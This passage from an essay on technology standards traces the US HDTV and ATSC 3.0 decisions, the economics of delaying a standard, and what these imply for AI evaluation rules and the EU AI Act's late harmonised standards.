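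Broadcasters disagree about a compulsory date. Sinclair, another large station owner, wants a coordinated timetable. Jacobson (2026), in *Weigel To FCC*, reports that Weigel Broadcasting opposes a mandated overnight switch, largely because its business relies on the extra channels it runs under the current digital standard.

Edward Czarnecki, who sits on ATSC's board but wrote as an individual, made the most careful argument for a target date in a September 2026 filing to the FCC. *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) describes how he compared an early target date, a later one and no date at all. Broadcasters, manufacturers and viewers are each waiting for the others, and Czarnecki concludes that an indefinite transition is least able to get them moving. He adds the condition that ATSC 3.0 can preserve or expand what broadcasting does for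 the public.

Opponents dispute that condition. The think tank Free State Foundation's *Rather Than Mandate Standards, the FCC Should Encourage Innovation* (2026) calls ATSC 3.0 unproven and costly, and argues that a mandate would cut short its competition with streaming and 5G. The foundation's later piece, *The FCC Should Not Mandate the Next Gen TV Transition* (2026), adds that a mandate would remove the pressure to improve the standard, and that the FCC may lack the legal power to impose a mandate. It is hard to tell who is right while the simulcast duty lasts. Stations have not shown what ATSC 3.0 can do, partly because they have to squeeze it into shared channels.

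Meanwhile, the new signal reached all of the 25 largest markets with a launch in Cleveland in July 2026, according to Winslow (2026) in *NextGen TV Launches in Cleveland*. But Butts (2026) judges in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* that the NAB's dates are now highly unlikely to hold because the FCC has put off its decision for so long.

On 2 December 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 or any other option, including 5G broadcasting, auctioning the spectrum and doing nothing. Tayloe and Daneman (2026) report in *Carr* that he expects the question to come before the FCC in 2027. At the same event Rob Folliard of Gray asked for "a hard sunset date", because manufacturers are reluctant to commit to the new equipment without one.

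## Was the delay worth it?

In 1990 the FCC planned to choose an HDTV system by mid-1993. It adopted its standard in December 1996, three and a half years late. The delay looks wise given that Japan and Europe had by then spent heavily on analog systems and lost faith in them. But it also had drawbacks, and the resulting standard was still hard to change.

### Japan and Europe chose early

NHK, the Japanese public broadcaster, began work on HDTV in the late 1960s and made its first experimental transmissions in 1979. Its service, Hi-Vision, used an analog signal of 1,125 lines sent by satellite, so NHK did not have to fit it into a 6 MHz channel. Farrell and Shapiro report that NHK spent about $150 million on the basic technology. Japanese companies and the government may have spent as much as $1.3 billion, counting related technology. Hi-Vision began broadcasting an hour a day in June 1989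 and expanded to eight hours a day in November 1991. NHK expected it to account for a sixth of all broadcasts by 1997 and almost half by 2000.

Few people bought sets. Early ones cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a cheaper model that Sharp introduced around the start of 1992 cost about $8,000. Beltz's *Lessons from the Cutting Edge*, a 1993 article against industrial policy, puts total sales at 10,000 sets by that year, when experts had predicted more than 1.3 million. On those figures, Japan had spent about $130,000 on development for every set sold, although some of the technology had other uses. In June 1992, a member of an advisory group to Japan's telecommunications ministry said publicly that consumer demand required "a strategic retreat" from analog HDTV. By 1993, Japanese manufacturers were working openly on digital systems.

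Europe started later and relied more on law. In 1986 the European Community (EC) and several large manufacturers set up a joint venture, Eureka 95, to develop a European system. The EC put in $180 million, and two of the manufacturers, Philips and Thomson, planned to spend $3.8 billion by 1995. Eureka's analog HDTV format, HD-MAC, had 1,250 lines. A simpler analog format, D2-MAC, was meant to move viewers gradually towards it.

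An EC directive of 1986 required high-powered television satellites to use MAC. As Beltz recounts, it did not cover medium-powered satellites, and a successful one, Astra, went up in 1988. The next year Rupert Murdoch launched Sky Television in ordinary PAL. In 1990 Sky took over British Satellite Broadcasting, the only company using MAC commercially. The European Commission kept defending MAC through 1992, proposing to close the loophole and spend another $1 billion, but gave up in the spring of 1993.

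Choosing early was only part of what went wrong. The sets were too expensive, there was little to watch on them, several satellites failed, and broadcasters in both places preferred cheaper ways to improve the existing picture. A digital system at $8,000 a set might have sold just as badly. The early choice did most of its damage after 1990, when digital television appeared. By then the sponsors of the analog systems had money and reputations to protect, and the Commission took almost three years to give up on analog.

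Beltz concludes that competition beat planning, but she draws the contrast too sharply. She estimates that Japan and Europe had put $1–2 billion of public money into HDTV by early 1993, against less than $200 million in the United States. However, the American contest was not a free market, since the FCC set the terms and intended to pick the winner. Beltz also says that the FCC told competitors from the start to aim for a digital system if they could, but its 1988 decisions contain no such request.

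### Two earlier American choices

The FCC had made an early choice of its own in October 1950, when it adopted CBS's colour system. The system was useless to owners of existing sets, and it was mechanical, though many in the industry thought an electronic one was feasible and better. RCA, which had a rival system, kept criticising the CBS system, and almost nobody developed it commercially. Late in 1953 the FCC reversed itself and approved NTSC colour, and even CBS supported the change.

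The FCC could correct that mistake in three years because so few people had bought the equipment. Europe could drop MAC for the same reason. Americans were stuck with another early choice, NTSC colour, because it was good enough to succeed. An early standard is therefore most likely to become locked in when it is mediocre but usable, since a really bad one tends to fail before anyone depends on it.

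Farrell and Shapiro suggest that if the country had waited "a little longer" in the 1950s, Americans might have had pictures as good as PAL's. But by their own account PAL came about 15 years after NTSC, which is a long time to go without colour. Still, their figures show that viewers made little use of the early start. Of 158 stations they studied in the 40 largest cities, 106 could transmit colour by 1957, but households did not buy colour sets in significant numbers until the mid-1960s.

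AM stereo radio went wrong in a different way. The FCC withdrew its choice of system and left the decision to the market, but the competitors went back to the government for help against one another. Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, describe how some of them persuaded the FCC to revoke its approval of equipment from a rival, Harris. Harris had to withdraw for a time, and stations using its system had to stop broadcasting in stereo. Harris later gave up, and its stations moved to Motorola's system.

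Farrell and Shapiro call AM stereo a debacle, in which the FCC let the market decide "and then let the market languish". Markets sometimes do better. When economists discussed their paper, Sam Peltzman pointed to video recorders, where two standards had competed successfully without any government decision. AM stereo had no process that would end in a choice, whereas the HDTV contest had test laboratories, a committee and a published date, though the date slipped.

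### What the delay cost

Viewers probably lost little from the delay. Farrell and Shapiro calculate that if HDTV's better picture was worth 25 cents an hour, a household watching seven hours a day would have gained a little over $600 a year, or about $3,000 over five years. The HDTV sets on sale in Japan cost more than twice that. In American surveys, many people said they would pay no more than a few hundred dollars extra. Most families would have been wise to wait for cheaper sets whatever the FCC did.

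The two economists go further and argue that a later standard might have spread faster. The price of sets depended mainly on progress in electronics, which would continue while the FCC deliberated, and a later standard could use that progress. They thought a reasonable delay might even bring HDTV to 20% of homes sooner.

The best parallel in favour of waiting is the fax machine. The first analog machines took six minutes to send a page, and North America never had more than 142,000 of them. A second analog generation took three minutes and peaked at 180,000. The digital generation, with a standard agreed in 1979, took one minute, and by 1990 North America had 5.7 million. But fax machines needed no broadcasters or programmes, so their success is weak evidence about television. Digital television spread slowly, and after eight years fewer than 3% of homes had a set that could decode it.

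The unused spectrum was a more serious loss. From 1987 the FCC reserved vacant UHF channels for broadcasters when mobile telephone companies could have used them. Farrell and Shapiro estimated that one such channel in Los Angeles was worth about $400 million. In 1991 a mobile telephone franchise typically sold for about $150 per resident, of which they attributed $130 to the spectrum. With 13 million residents, that made a 25 MHz licence worth about $1.7 billion, and a television channel takes up 6 MHz, roughly a quarter of that bandwidth.

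They admit that the figure is a rough estimate. A third telephone company would have earned less than the first two, for example, and telephones could have used other frequencies, some of which carried services less valuable than television. On the other hand, the sale price leaves out the benefit to telephone customers.

The 2008 auction of channels 52 to 69 provides a rough check on the $400 million estimate for Los Angeles, which works out at $31 per person. The auction raised $20 billion. Divided among 18 channels and some 300 million people, that is less than $4 per person for each channel, or less than $8 if only half of the spectrum was for sale. Spectrum in a crowded city is worth more than average, and conditions had changed by 2008, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that $400 million was much too high.

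A delay costs the use of a channel for the extra years, not the channel's full value. At a return of 5% a year, losing the use of a $400 million channel for three and a half years costs about $70 million. That figure may overstate the effect of the late decision. In 1992, when the FCC expected to choose a standard the following year, it planned to end NTSC broadcasts in 2008. It chose the standard more than three years late, but full-power stations switched off NTSC in June 2009, about one year behind the old plan. Most of the spectrum cost came from the FCC's decision to give every station a second channel for a long transition, which it would probably have made whenever it chose a standard.

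The remaining drawback is harder to measure in dollars. Broadcasters had started the process and did much to run it, so the FCC asked how to fit HDTV into existing broadcasting rather than how best to bring it into homes. Farrell and Shapiro would have preferred to move television to cable and satellite and free the airwaves for telephones. They also feared that the contest would produce an excellent but expensive system, because laboratories could measure picture quality far better than they could predict manufacturing costs.

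SuperNTSC, an improved analog system from the inventor Yves Faroudja, was a cheaper option. It would have added about $300 to the price of a set and cost each station about $300,000. Faroudja withdrew it from the contest after the FCC said it wanted full HDTV first, but he thought stations could probably still adopt his improvements without FCC approval.

### The computer industry's objections

Waiting until 1996 gave the FCC a digital standard, but the computer industry thought parts of it were already out of date. The industry objected mainly to interlaced scanning, which draws each picture in two passes, because computer screens draw every line in one pass (progressive scanning). If the standard allowed even one interlaced format, every computer that received television would need to convert it.

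The complaint was mild at first. In November 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project (1995), a group of computer makers, wrote to Wiley's advisory committee to endorse the standard with one exception. It wanted the committee to plan to phase out the interlaced HDTV formats as soon as progressive technology was ready.

By the following summer a newer coalition, CICATS, which included Microsoft, Apple and Intel, wanted much more. Its *Technical Details of the Proposed Base-Line Format* (1996) accepted the proposed methods of transmission and compression but asked the FCC not to specify any picture format. If the FCC insisted on one, CICATS wanted a single progressive format of about 480 lines. Stations could later send an extra layer of data to raise the resolution. Old sets would ignore it and show the basic picture, while new sets would combine the two. CICATS claimed that its receivers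 would need a fifth to a quarter of the memory needed for all 18 formats in the committee's proposal.

This was an attempt to design a standard that could improve without making anyone's set useless. But a rebuttal of Apple's similar demands, in the same advisory committee file as the computer makers' letter, argues that coding a picture in layers is less efficient than coding it all at once. A 6 MHz channel had no spare bits. The rebuttal also defends interlacing as a useful form of compression and says a circuit to convert it would take up only a small part of one chip. CICATS did not answer either point with a finished HDTV system that the laboratories could test against the committee's.

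CICATS also foresaw that the standard's error correction could become locked in. The proposed method was good enough for pictures, where viewers may not notice a few wrong bits, but perhaps not for computer programs, where one wrong bit can matter. CICATS asked for a study within a year. It warned that a fix might require changes to MPEG-2, the underlying compression standard, and that those changes would be impossible once the FCC had mandated MPEG-2 and people were using it.

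The November 1996 settlement gave the computer companies part of what they wanted by keeping picture formats out of the FCC's rules. But under the agreement, published as *The Compromise Position Between the TV and PC Industries* (1996), the industry's voluntary standard would keep its table of formats unchanged. Broadcasters and set makers could still use interlaced formats as planned, and the computer industry would have to win support for its preferred formats in the market. The rest of the standard, including MPEG-2, became compulsory.

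### The dispute over 8-VSB

Within three years some broadcasters wanted to reopen the decision on one of those compulsory parts, the eight-level transmission method called 8-VSB. It sends the data as a single fast stream. In cities the signal bounces off buildings, so an aerial picks up several copies at slightly different times. The late copies of one piece of data overlap the next piece, and the receiver has to work out the echoes and cancel them.

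Europe had chosen a different method, COFDM, which splits the data among many narrow carriers that each send their share slowly. Because each piece of data lasts longer and is followed by a short guard interval, most echoes die away before they can interfere. But 8-VSB was about twice as power-efficient, so a station using it could cover the same area with a weaker transmitter.

In 1999 the station owner Sinclair ran tests in Baltimore in which receivers with indoor aerials struggled to get a good picture from 8-VSB. That October it asked the FCC to allow COFDM as an alternative. According to Current's *Uneasy dilemma for public TV*, Sinclair said that an extra $18 chip would let a receiver handle both methods. Zenith, which had invented 8-VSB, answered with simulations in which newer receivers outperformed COFDM. Early in 2000 Sinclair invited anyone to try indoor reception at the House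 of Representatives, and said that in six and a half hours nobody got a solid picture from any of Washington's five digital stations.

The FCC rejected the petition in February 2000. Its engineers had found that each method had advantages and neither was clearly better overall. The FCC blamed the bad reception on early receivers, which manufacturers were already improving. It also thought a second standard would bring back the danger of sets that worked in one city but not in another. Sinclair had proposed that a task force settle the matter in 120 days, but the FCC expected the process to take years, because Europe and Japan used different versions of COFDM and the United States would have to choose among them and test for interference.

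Broadcasters then paid for their own trials, which cost $2.1 million according to Television Digest (2001). TV Technology's *Tests support 8VSB* describes measurements at about 300 outdoor and 65 indoor sites around Washington, Baltimore and Cleveland. In January 2001, a joint committee of two broadcasters' associations voted 26 to 3 that there was not enough evidence to add COFDM (MSTV/NAB, 2001). The same resolution called for urgent improvement of 8-VSB, so the reception problem was real. In *Dermot Nolan Critiques NAB/MSTV Decision to Reject COFDM in Favor of 8-VSB*, Nolan (2001) argued that a faulty receiver had spoiled the COFDM results. The FCC (2001) declined on 18 January to revisit its decision.

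The FCC may well have been right about the receivers. But its argument about delay and confusion would have applied almost as strongly if COFDM had been the better method, and it applied even before many households had bought digital sets. David MacCarn, a technologist at the Boston public station WGBH, suggested taking a couple of years to test both systems because, with so few sets sold, a change would not yet be "such a big deal". An executive at the public broadcaster PBS replied that stations didn't have time, because cable and satellite companies were expanding their digital services. The standard was hard to change even with few sets in use, because the industry had already made its plans around it.

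COFDM received little consideration during the long contest. Harvey Arnold, a Sinclair engineer, said that he and his colleagues had voted against it in the early 1990s because there was no hardware to test, and that he would now vote differently. According to the FCC's engineers, American and Canadian broadcasters looked for someone to build the hardware in 1994 and took a proposal to the advisory committee in 1995. By then the Grand Alliance had nearly finished its system. The committee acknowledged that COFDM handled echoes well but concluded that it would not be superior for American use.

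Some of Sinclair's supporters wanted a different service. Dennis Haarsager, who ran a public station in Washington state, accepted that 8-VSB might be as good as anything for sending HDTV to the places analog stations already reached. But he also wanted to reach cars and handheld devices with poor aerials, and the contest had not been designed to test that kind of reception. ATSC 3.0, which the FCC first allowed in 2017, uses a multi-carrier method from the same family as COFDM.

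### Waiting, competition and luck

Farrell and Shapiro call HDTV "seriously flawed even as a single data point" for comparing centralised and competitive ways of choosing technology, because the United States also chose later than Japan and Europe. Part of the American advantage came from the passage of time. No country in the comparison waited without holding a contest, or held a contest and chose early, so the effect of waiting can't be separated from the effect of competition.

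The difference may also be political. In the discussion of their paper, the economist Linda Cohen argued that broadcasters, cable companies and others were competing to deliver television in the United States, so the government could not impose a standard as Japan and Europe had. If she is right, the FCC's reason for waiting was not that it understood the technology better.

The result might have been quite different without General Instrument's digital entry in June 1990. Farrell and Shapiro say that if the FCC had backed one developer early, all-digital HDTV might still have seemed a decade away in 1992. This view is probably too pessimistic about the technology. Nearly all of General Instrument's rivals produced digital designs within a year, so they must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. Digital prototypes also appeared in several European countries in the same period.

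But the rivals may have moved so fast only because General Instrument had shown that a fully digital system was possible and threatened to beat them. Before June 1990 they were all content to enter designs that were at least partly analog. Without that push, the FCC could easily have reached 1993 with only well-tested analog systems and chosen the best of them. It would then have waited six years for a standard that was about to become obsolete. Few people would have bought such expensive sets at first, and the FCC might have reversed its choice, as it did with CBS colour, or defended it, as the European Commission defended MAC.

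Open competition deserves credit for letting an obscure company enter and for making its rivals respond. It was also fairly cheap. By 1990 the American developers had each spent between $2 million and $100 million, so even with the duplicated work they had probably spent less in total than Japan.

The 6 MHz limit also deserves some credit, though Farrell and Shapiro regarded it as a costly favour to broadcasters. Japan and Europe sent HDTV by satellite, so their engineers had less reason to work on compression. The FCC had set the limit to save spectrum and did not foresee that it would lead to a digital standard.

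The timing was lucky. General Instrument entered on or near the last day, before the FCC had committed to anything. Americans also benefited from NHK's willingness to go first, since its demonstrations had prompted debate about HDTV in the United States in the 1980s. If every country had waited for someone else to develop the technology, the FCC would have had nothing to choose from.

The case for waiting is strongest for the years after 1993, when the FCC and its committee already had working digital systems to improve. They took about three and a half more years and got a better system, which the United States still uses thirty years later, and the delay did viewers little harm. The delay before June 1990 also turned out to be worthwhile, but nobody could have known that at the time.

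## When is it better to wait, and how do AI standards differ from television?

The FCC's delay turned out well partly by luck, and a regulator deciding about AI today can't know whether a breakthrough like General Instrument's is near. Since the 1970s, economists and technology scholars have studied the general question of when to wait, mostly with land, factories and cars in mind.

### Three rules for when to choose

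Farrell and Shapiro treat the choice of a television standard as a problem of when the authority should stop a contest between several incompatible systems and pick one. The systems are improving, partly by chance, but a system becomes much harder to improve once it is on sale, because every set and transmitter that people buy has the current design built in. The ideal rule would consider the quality of all the systems at once, but Farrell and Shapiro don't try to work it out. They compare three simple rules instead.

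Under a *deadline rule*, the authority sets a date and picks the best system available on that date. Under a *clear-lead rule*, it picks a system as soon as it leads the others by a margin set in advance. Under a *threshold rule*, it picks the first system to reach a set level of quality.

The clear-lead rule works badly when two or more systems are closely matched. The authority keeps waiting for one to pull ahead, even though all of them may be excellent and the country would gain from any of them. This is most likely when the competitors' progress is highly correlated. The threshold rule does not depend on how competing systems are doing. If one system reaches the required level today and three others are just behind, it may be worth waiting to see which of the four ends up best, particularly if they are likely to improve at different rates. Farrell and Shapiro compare the threshold rule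 to patent law, which protects an invention that is new and non-obvious enough, however close the runner-up was.

A deadline doesn't depend on how good the systems are, so it can force a choice just before a breakthrough or leave a good design unused for years. But the benefits of having a standard can change for reasons unrelated to the candidates, as when cheaper electronic components would make HDTV more worthwhile whichever system won. A deadline also leaves competitors less room for strategy, because they can't influence a date the way they can influence a measure of quality.

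The FCC had a deadline rule, a promise to choose in the second quarter of 1993, but applied it flexibly. Farrell and Shapiro presume that General Instrument entered at the last minute to keep its rivals from responding, but the process let them respond by redesigning their systems. One-at-a-time testing also gave developers with late slots more time to work and a chance to learn from earlier results. Developers with early slots asked whether they could have a second test if they made progress, and the answer was no, but "apparently not a rigid no".

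In February 1993, the three rules would probably have led to different decisions. A strict deadline would have made the FCC choose the best of the four digital systems that spring. A threshold rule might have done the same, since all four worked. A clear-lead rule would have meant more waiting, because no system was far enough ahead. Instead, the competitors merged. All three rules cover only choices between separate candidates, so they leave out the merger that produced the American standard.

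Legislators could apply any of these rules to AI by adopting the best available test on a set date, the first test that clearly outperforms the others, or the first that predicts dangerous behaviour well enough. People who want to wait for mature methods are usually proposing the last of these, a threshold rule. That rule may never produce a standard, and the companies subject to the test would supply much of the evidence on whether it was ready. A deadline avoids both problems but may turn a bad test into law, a risk the EU faced when the standards for its AI legislation ran late.

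### The value of keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic economic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates it with a piece of land that the owner can develop now, develop later or leave wild. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth if left wild, but the owner will find out before the second chance to develop it.

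The ordinary way to decide is to replace each uncertain future value with its average and pick the larger one. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done this, himself included. The mistake is that an owner who waits will choose after learning the true value. The correct method takes the better choice in each possible future and averages those. The difference between the two results is the *option value*:

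option value = E[max(wild, developed)] − max(E[wild], E[developed])

E is the expected, or average, value. The result is never negative, because more information before choosing can't make the owner's best choice worse on average.

For example, suppose the land will be worth 60 if developed, and either 100 or 0 if left wild, with equal chances. The wild land is worth 50 on average, so an owner using the ordinary method would build. But an owner who waits can keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth 100 and build if it turns out to be worth 0. Waiting is worth 80 on average, or 20 more than building now. The owner should build at once only if doing so earns more than 20 in the first period. This holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

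Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later analysed a firm that must decide whether to build a factory before it knows the future price of its product. They compare the firm's position to holding a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which can be worth keeping for a while before using. Fisher shows that their formula is equivalent to his.

Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Fisher says so directly, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats the chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A regulator who postpones an AI standard while nobody is working on better tests gains nothing. Cabral and Kretschmer's argument for patience also depends on learning. In Farrell and Simcoe's summary (*Four Paths to Compatibility*, 2011), a government may do best to prolong a contest between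 standards so that the participants can gather more information, provided settling on the worse standard would be very costly.

The theory also leaves open which decision to postpone. In the original case, the irreversible step was building on wild land, and Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such building to some extent. For AI, the hardest step to reverse may be releasing a dangerous system. If so, option value is a reason to delay the release, and perhaps to introduce an imperfect rule early to do so. It is a reason to delay the rule only to the extent that the rule itself is hard to undo.

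### The Collingridge dilemma

Fisher's landowner learns by waiting, but people often have to use a new technology to find out what it does, and by then they may depend on it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to control in its early stages, but people then know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

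Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it and scale it up.

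Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. When the cost of correction is unknown, he recommended options with low fixed costs. He also worried about fields in which a few experts dominate. In the 1930s the findings of the leading authority on lead came to determine an official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. The same could happen with an early AI threshold if only a few people have the knowledge to set it.

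Croy objects that this advice is hard to follow because flexibility costs money. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or known how much flexibility was worth paying for. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible solution. Croy also points out that most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor already fixed. These are fair criticisms of a general rule for technology, but they matter less for standards, because a regulator can make a reasonable guess at the cost of repeating a test or redesigning a form without predicting everything AI will do.

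*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and questions whether they still hold. The assumption about power, that someone can control a technology while it is young, is doubtful for AI because a government with few technical staff may have less control over AI at the start than it will later.

The dilemma applies both to AI systems and to the tests for them. The systems may become hard to control while regulators wait for better tests, and a test adopted too early may become hard to replace. The FCC had to worry mainly about the standard, because the old television service was harmless. There is also some evidence that agreement gets harder with time. Farrell and Simcoe cite a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its delays grew as the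 internet became a commercial platform and companies had more at stake.

### A simple model of the choice

Most standards can be replaced, unlike the development by Fisher's landowner, but at a higher cost than Collingridge wanted. The following two-period model uses invented numbers to illustrate how much that cost matters.

A regulator can fix today's method as the rule now, or wait one period. By the second period a better method may have appeared, with probability p. The other quantities are:

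- v1, the benefit of having today's method in force during the first period
- v, its benefit in the second period
- V, the benefit of the better method in the second period
- s, the cost of replacing a rule that is already in force

A regulator who waits gets nothing in the first period, but can then adopt the best available method without paying s:

waiting = v + p × (V − v)

A regulator who acts now gets v1 and v. If the better method appears, the regulator switches to it only if the gain is greater than the cost:

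fixing now = v1 + v + p × max(0, V − v − s)

Subtracting one from the other shows that fixing the rule now is better if

v1 > p × (the smaller of V − v and s)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from committing too early. If a better method appears, the regulator will either switch at cost s or keep the old method and lose V − v, whichever is the smaller loss. When s is very large, the rule is effectively permanent, like a building on wild land. Any first-period benefit justifies acting if s is zero.

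| | v1 | V − v | s | p | Fixing now minus waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like television | 2 | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 × 50 = −23 |
| Like a reporting rule | 10 | 50 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +8 |

The regulator should wait in the television case. The early benefit is small, because viewers already have a service and few would buy the first expensive sets, and replacing the standard would cost more than the improvement is worth. In the reporting case, the regulator should act because the early information is worth more and the rule is easy to change.

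The cost of replacement, s, accounts for most of the difference between the television and AI results. If v1 in the television case rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the result is still −15. If only s changes, falling to 4, the result is zero.

So far the better method has had the same chance of appearing whatever the regulator does, which is probably unrealistic. Let pF be the chance if the regulator fixes a rule now, and pW the chance if the regulator waits. Then

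fixing now minus waiting = v1 + pF × max(0, V − v − s) − pW × (V − v)

An official method could discourage work on alternatives, because developers would build their systems around it and researchers would have less reason to look for something else. Suppose that in the reporting case this lowers pF to 0.2, while pW stays at 0.5. The result is

10 + 0.2 × 46 − 0.5 × 50 = −5.8

and the regulator should now wait. But a rule can also speed up learning, because using a method exposes its faults. The NanoDefine project, for example, followed Europe's early definition of nanomaterials. If use raises pF to 0.6, the result is

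10 + 0.6 × 46 − 0.5 × 50 = +12.6

The break-even pF is about 0.33. On these numbers, an early rule could reduce the chance of a better method by a third and still be worth having. pF makes no difference in the television case, because the regulator would not switch even if something better appeared.

The model optimistically assumes that regulators recognise a better method at once and switch whenever it is worth doing so, which the European Commission failed to do with MAC. It also assumes that an early rule does some good. A test that declares dangerous systems safe could make v1 negative, and then even a rule that costs nothing to replace would not be worth adopting.

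### Television and AI compared

The television column below summarises the FCC's experience. The AI column is an inference from how such rules would probably work.

| | Television | AI evaluations and compute reports | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm during the wait | Viewers kept the old picture | Possibly severe | Higher v1, if the rule would prevent the harm |
| Cost of revision | New sets, converters and transmitters | New tests, software and legal text | Lower s |
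| Installed base | Millions of homes and well over a thousand stations | A small number of developers and testers | Lower s, but organised resistance |
| Gaming the measure | Little to gain, since viewers see the picture | Much to gain | Lower v as developers adapt |
| Speed of change | Better electronics, but the same human eye | The systems under test keep changing | Higher p, but lower v |
| Reward for a better method | Royalties and a head start | Little, unless someone pays for it | Lower pW |

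The most obvious reason to act sooner on AI than on television is the harm that could occur during the wait. But the benefit of an early rule is only the harm that rule would prevent, which may be a small part of the harm AI causes in the meantime. An unreliable evaluation could also persuade a company or a regulator that a dangerous system is safe. A compute report carries less of this risk, because it gives the size of a training run without assessing whether the system is safe.

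AI standards should usually be easier to revise than television standards. The FCC could do little about the cost of replacing NTSC once people had bought their sets. Legislators have much more influence over how hard an AI rule is to change, because much of the difficulty is legal. If they write a test into a statute, changing it takes another statute. If the statute requires testing and leaves the method to an agency, the agency can update it, though American workplace-safety rules show that even agencies can take a decade. Revision also creates a problem that television did not have in the same form. When a test changes, its new results may not be comparable with the old ones, and regulators may lose track of whether systems are becoming more dangerous.

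Far fewer organisations would have to change for AI than for television. But Farrell and Simcoe note that companies typically favour standards that preserve their existing investments, and may try to block or delay a new one if their rivals are further ahead in using it. A few large AI developers could organise resistance far more easily than millions of television owners. They would also have more reason to resist if insurers, government buyers and other countries had copied the first version of a test into their own rules.

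Gaming is a strong reason for caution about early AI standards. The FCC faced a mild version of the problem. Each developer knew best what its sets would cost to make, and had a motive to say that the cost was low. Farrell and Shapiro put little trust in these claims. They described a payment scheme in which the winner would earn the difference between the net benefit of its system and that of the runner-up, so that no developer could gain by lying about costs, but they did not think the scheme was practical for the FCC.

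With AI, the developer's private knowledge may concern safety itself. A developer could train a system on tasks that resemble the official test, or plan a training run to fall just below a reporting threshold. Making a measure official could therefore make it less informative, which favours waiting for methods that are harder to game. But developers have little reason to game a test that has no legal consequences, so regulators may not find out how well it resists gaming until they start to use it.

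Rapid change makes a better method more likely to appear soon, which is a reason to wait. But an even better one will probably follow, and a regulator who waits every time will never act. The FCC could judge each television system by how good it looked to viewers, whose eyesight hardly changes, but an AI test has to keep up with the systems it measures and may not stay mature for long. This strengthens the case for a deadline. Farrell and Shapiro thought a deadline made sense when the benefits of a standard change independently of the candidates' quality, and the need for AI rules probably grows as systems become more capable, whether or not the tests improve.

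In television, private companies also had a reason to invent something better while the FCC waited. People in the industry told Farrell and Shapiro that royalties might be about $20 a set, less than 1% of the likely price, and the winner would also know its own system better than anyone else. The reward was badly matched to the contribution, since General Instrument would have received little for pushing almost everyone into digital television if it had lost. Even so, the prize attracted several serious competitors.

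Nobody collects a royalty on each AI system that passes a safety test, and the main customers for a better test are the companies whose own systems might do badly on it. Farrell and Simcoe observe that private firms have little incentive to contribute technology to a standard when they see no commercial opportunity, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories. Waiting for AI methods to improve may therefore achieve less than waiting did for television, unless governments or developers pay for the research. A legal duty to test would help by creating customers for people who design tests, but a duty to use one particular test would take away most of the market for every other test.

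Another difference favours waiting. AI products can work without a common test, so early agreement on a standard is worth less than it was for television. Farrell and Simcoe think government standards are least controversial when coordination brings large gains and the best solution is fairly clear, as with driving on the right side of the road. They warn that in highly technical fields governments may lack expertise, be influenced by industry or become locked in to their own choice. A common form for reporting compute is somewhat like the driving rule, because agreeing on one way to count may matter more than finding the best way. An evaluation is much less like it, because a shared test has little value if it doesn't detect the danger.

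## What happened when the EU made AI rules wait for standards?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. The first of these were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would show firms how to comply were late. Five weeks before that date, legislators chose to postpone the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

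An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, or because it is a safety component of a product covered by a product-safety law listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can borrow money as examples of the first kind, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy.

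The Act does not fix a method for measuring any of this, which is normal in EU product law. Since 1985 legislators have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. The Commission asks a recognised standards body to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a firm following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. Firms may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods are good enough.

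The EU had therefore separated the duties from the methods for meeting them. The duties could have taken effect before the standards were ready, but firms would have had to comply without their usual guide.

### Why the standards were late

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are the private bodies writing the standards. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In June 2025, after that date had passed, it amended the request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

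The timetable was never very realistic. As the European Commission noted in its amended request, its first request concerned the proposal for the Act, and legislators did not publish the final text until July 2024. That left nine months before the first deadline, and the amended request allowed about two months.

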